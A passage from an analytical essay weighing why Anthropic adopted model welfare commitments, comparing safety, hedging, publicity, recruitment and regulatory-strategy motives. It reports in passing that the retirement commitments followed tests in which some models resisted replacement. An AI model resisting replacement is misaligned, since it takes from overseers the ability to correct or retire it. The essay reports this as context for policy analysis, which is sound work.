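| Recruitment | Choose measures that appeal to the researchers it wants to hire |
| Publicity | Prefer visible gestures that set it apart from competitors |
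| Safety | Target whatever makes models resist control, and test whether the measures work |
| Hedging | Take cheap steps that keep its options open in case models turn out to matter |

Safety best explains the retirement commitments, since Anthropic introduced them after tests in which some models resisted replacement. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also said Claude's sense of security and well-being matters for Claude's sake and because it may affect the model's judgement and safety. If safety is the main reason, Anthropic should be willing to publish tests of whether its promises change how models behave, and to drop any promises that don't.

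Hedging explains the choice of measures such as keeping model weights, which costs little and leaves open the possibility of doing more for a model later. Anthropic describes itself as trying to respond reasonably under uncertainty, as a person would who took seriously a small chance of doing a serious wrong. A company worried about legal risk might do much the same without trying to prevent a new law, because a file of welfare assessments would leave it better prepared for one.

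Publicity may partly explain the newsletter and perhaps the constitution, which Nolan says separated Anthropic further from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But much of Anthropic's business comes from enterprises. A 2025 report that Nolan cites put its share of the enterprise market for language models at 32%, against 25% for OpenAI, which disputes the figures. Businesses that buy software to do repetitive work have little reason to want a supplier that publicly questions whether the software minds the work. They may still take this concern as a sign that Anthropic is careful in general, which is how it markets itself.

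There is little evidence on whether welfare commitments help companies recruit. In the 2024 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance that current systems had experiences at 1%, so the commitments would probably not sway most researchers. A company competing for a few hundred unusual people might still benefit, because those who care about the question may care a great deal. Data on job applications before and after the announcements would help show whether the commitments attract applicants.

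Anthropic's willingness to publish awkward findings is consistent with sincere concern. A conflict between a model's interests and a large amount of revenue would test that concern, but Anthropic has so far chosen measures that avoid such a conflict. Its readiness to act when action costs 0.02% of revenue does not show what it would do if the cost were 10%.

A company can have all these motives at once, and different employees may have different ones. Under the inequality, if safety benefits alone outweigh the direct cost and any demands the commitments invite, the developer should keep its commitments even if there is no chance of a mandate.

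### The strategic reading at its best and worst

Someone who believed in a strategic motive could concede that no mandate is near and still argue that the commitments are worthwhile, because their direct cost is tiny, the possible loss is enormous, and opinion could change quickly if models became more lifelike. On this view, the few people able to start a campaign follow Anthropic closely and know what it has done, so the company may not need to reassure the public. It can talk to these people before they are angry or well funded, and its practices could become the standard that later legislators copy. It might also act alone and let competitors free ride, because its own potential loss far exceeds the cost. Baron's theory of self-regulation supports part of this argument, since firms must often decide how to behave before they know whether activists will target them.

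Each step in this argument is an inference. The theory comes from work on pollution and consumer boycotts, and neither Maxwell and colleagues nor Baron discussed AI welfare in that work. Akerman argues that regulation may come but does not claim that voluntary commitments would delay it, and instead treats Anthropic's disclosures as part of what makes the risk real. Suleyman likewise expects concern for AI welfare to strengthen demands for rights, as do Hoel and Aguirre, but they too are predicting and have not measured any such effect.

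Anyone who reads the commitments as strategic must also explain why Anthropic did not choose an easier plan. A developer that only wanted to avoid a welfare mandate could publish no welfare assessments, support bills like Ohio's, and train its models to tell users they have no feelings to protect. No frontier developer appears among the supporters listed for the Ohio bill's first two hearings, and Anthropic has trained Claude to treat whether it has feelings as an open question.
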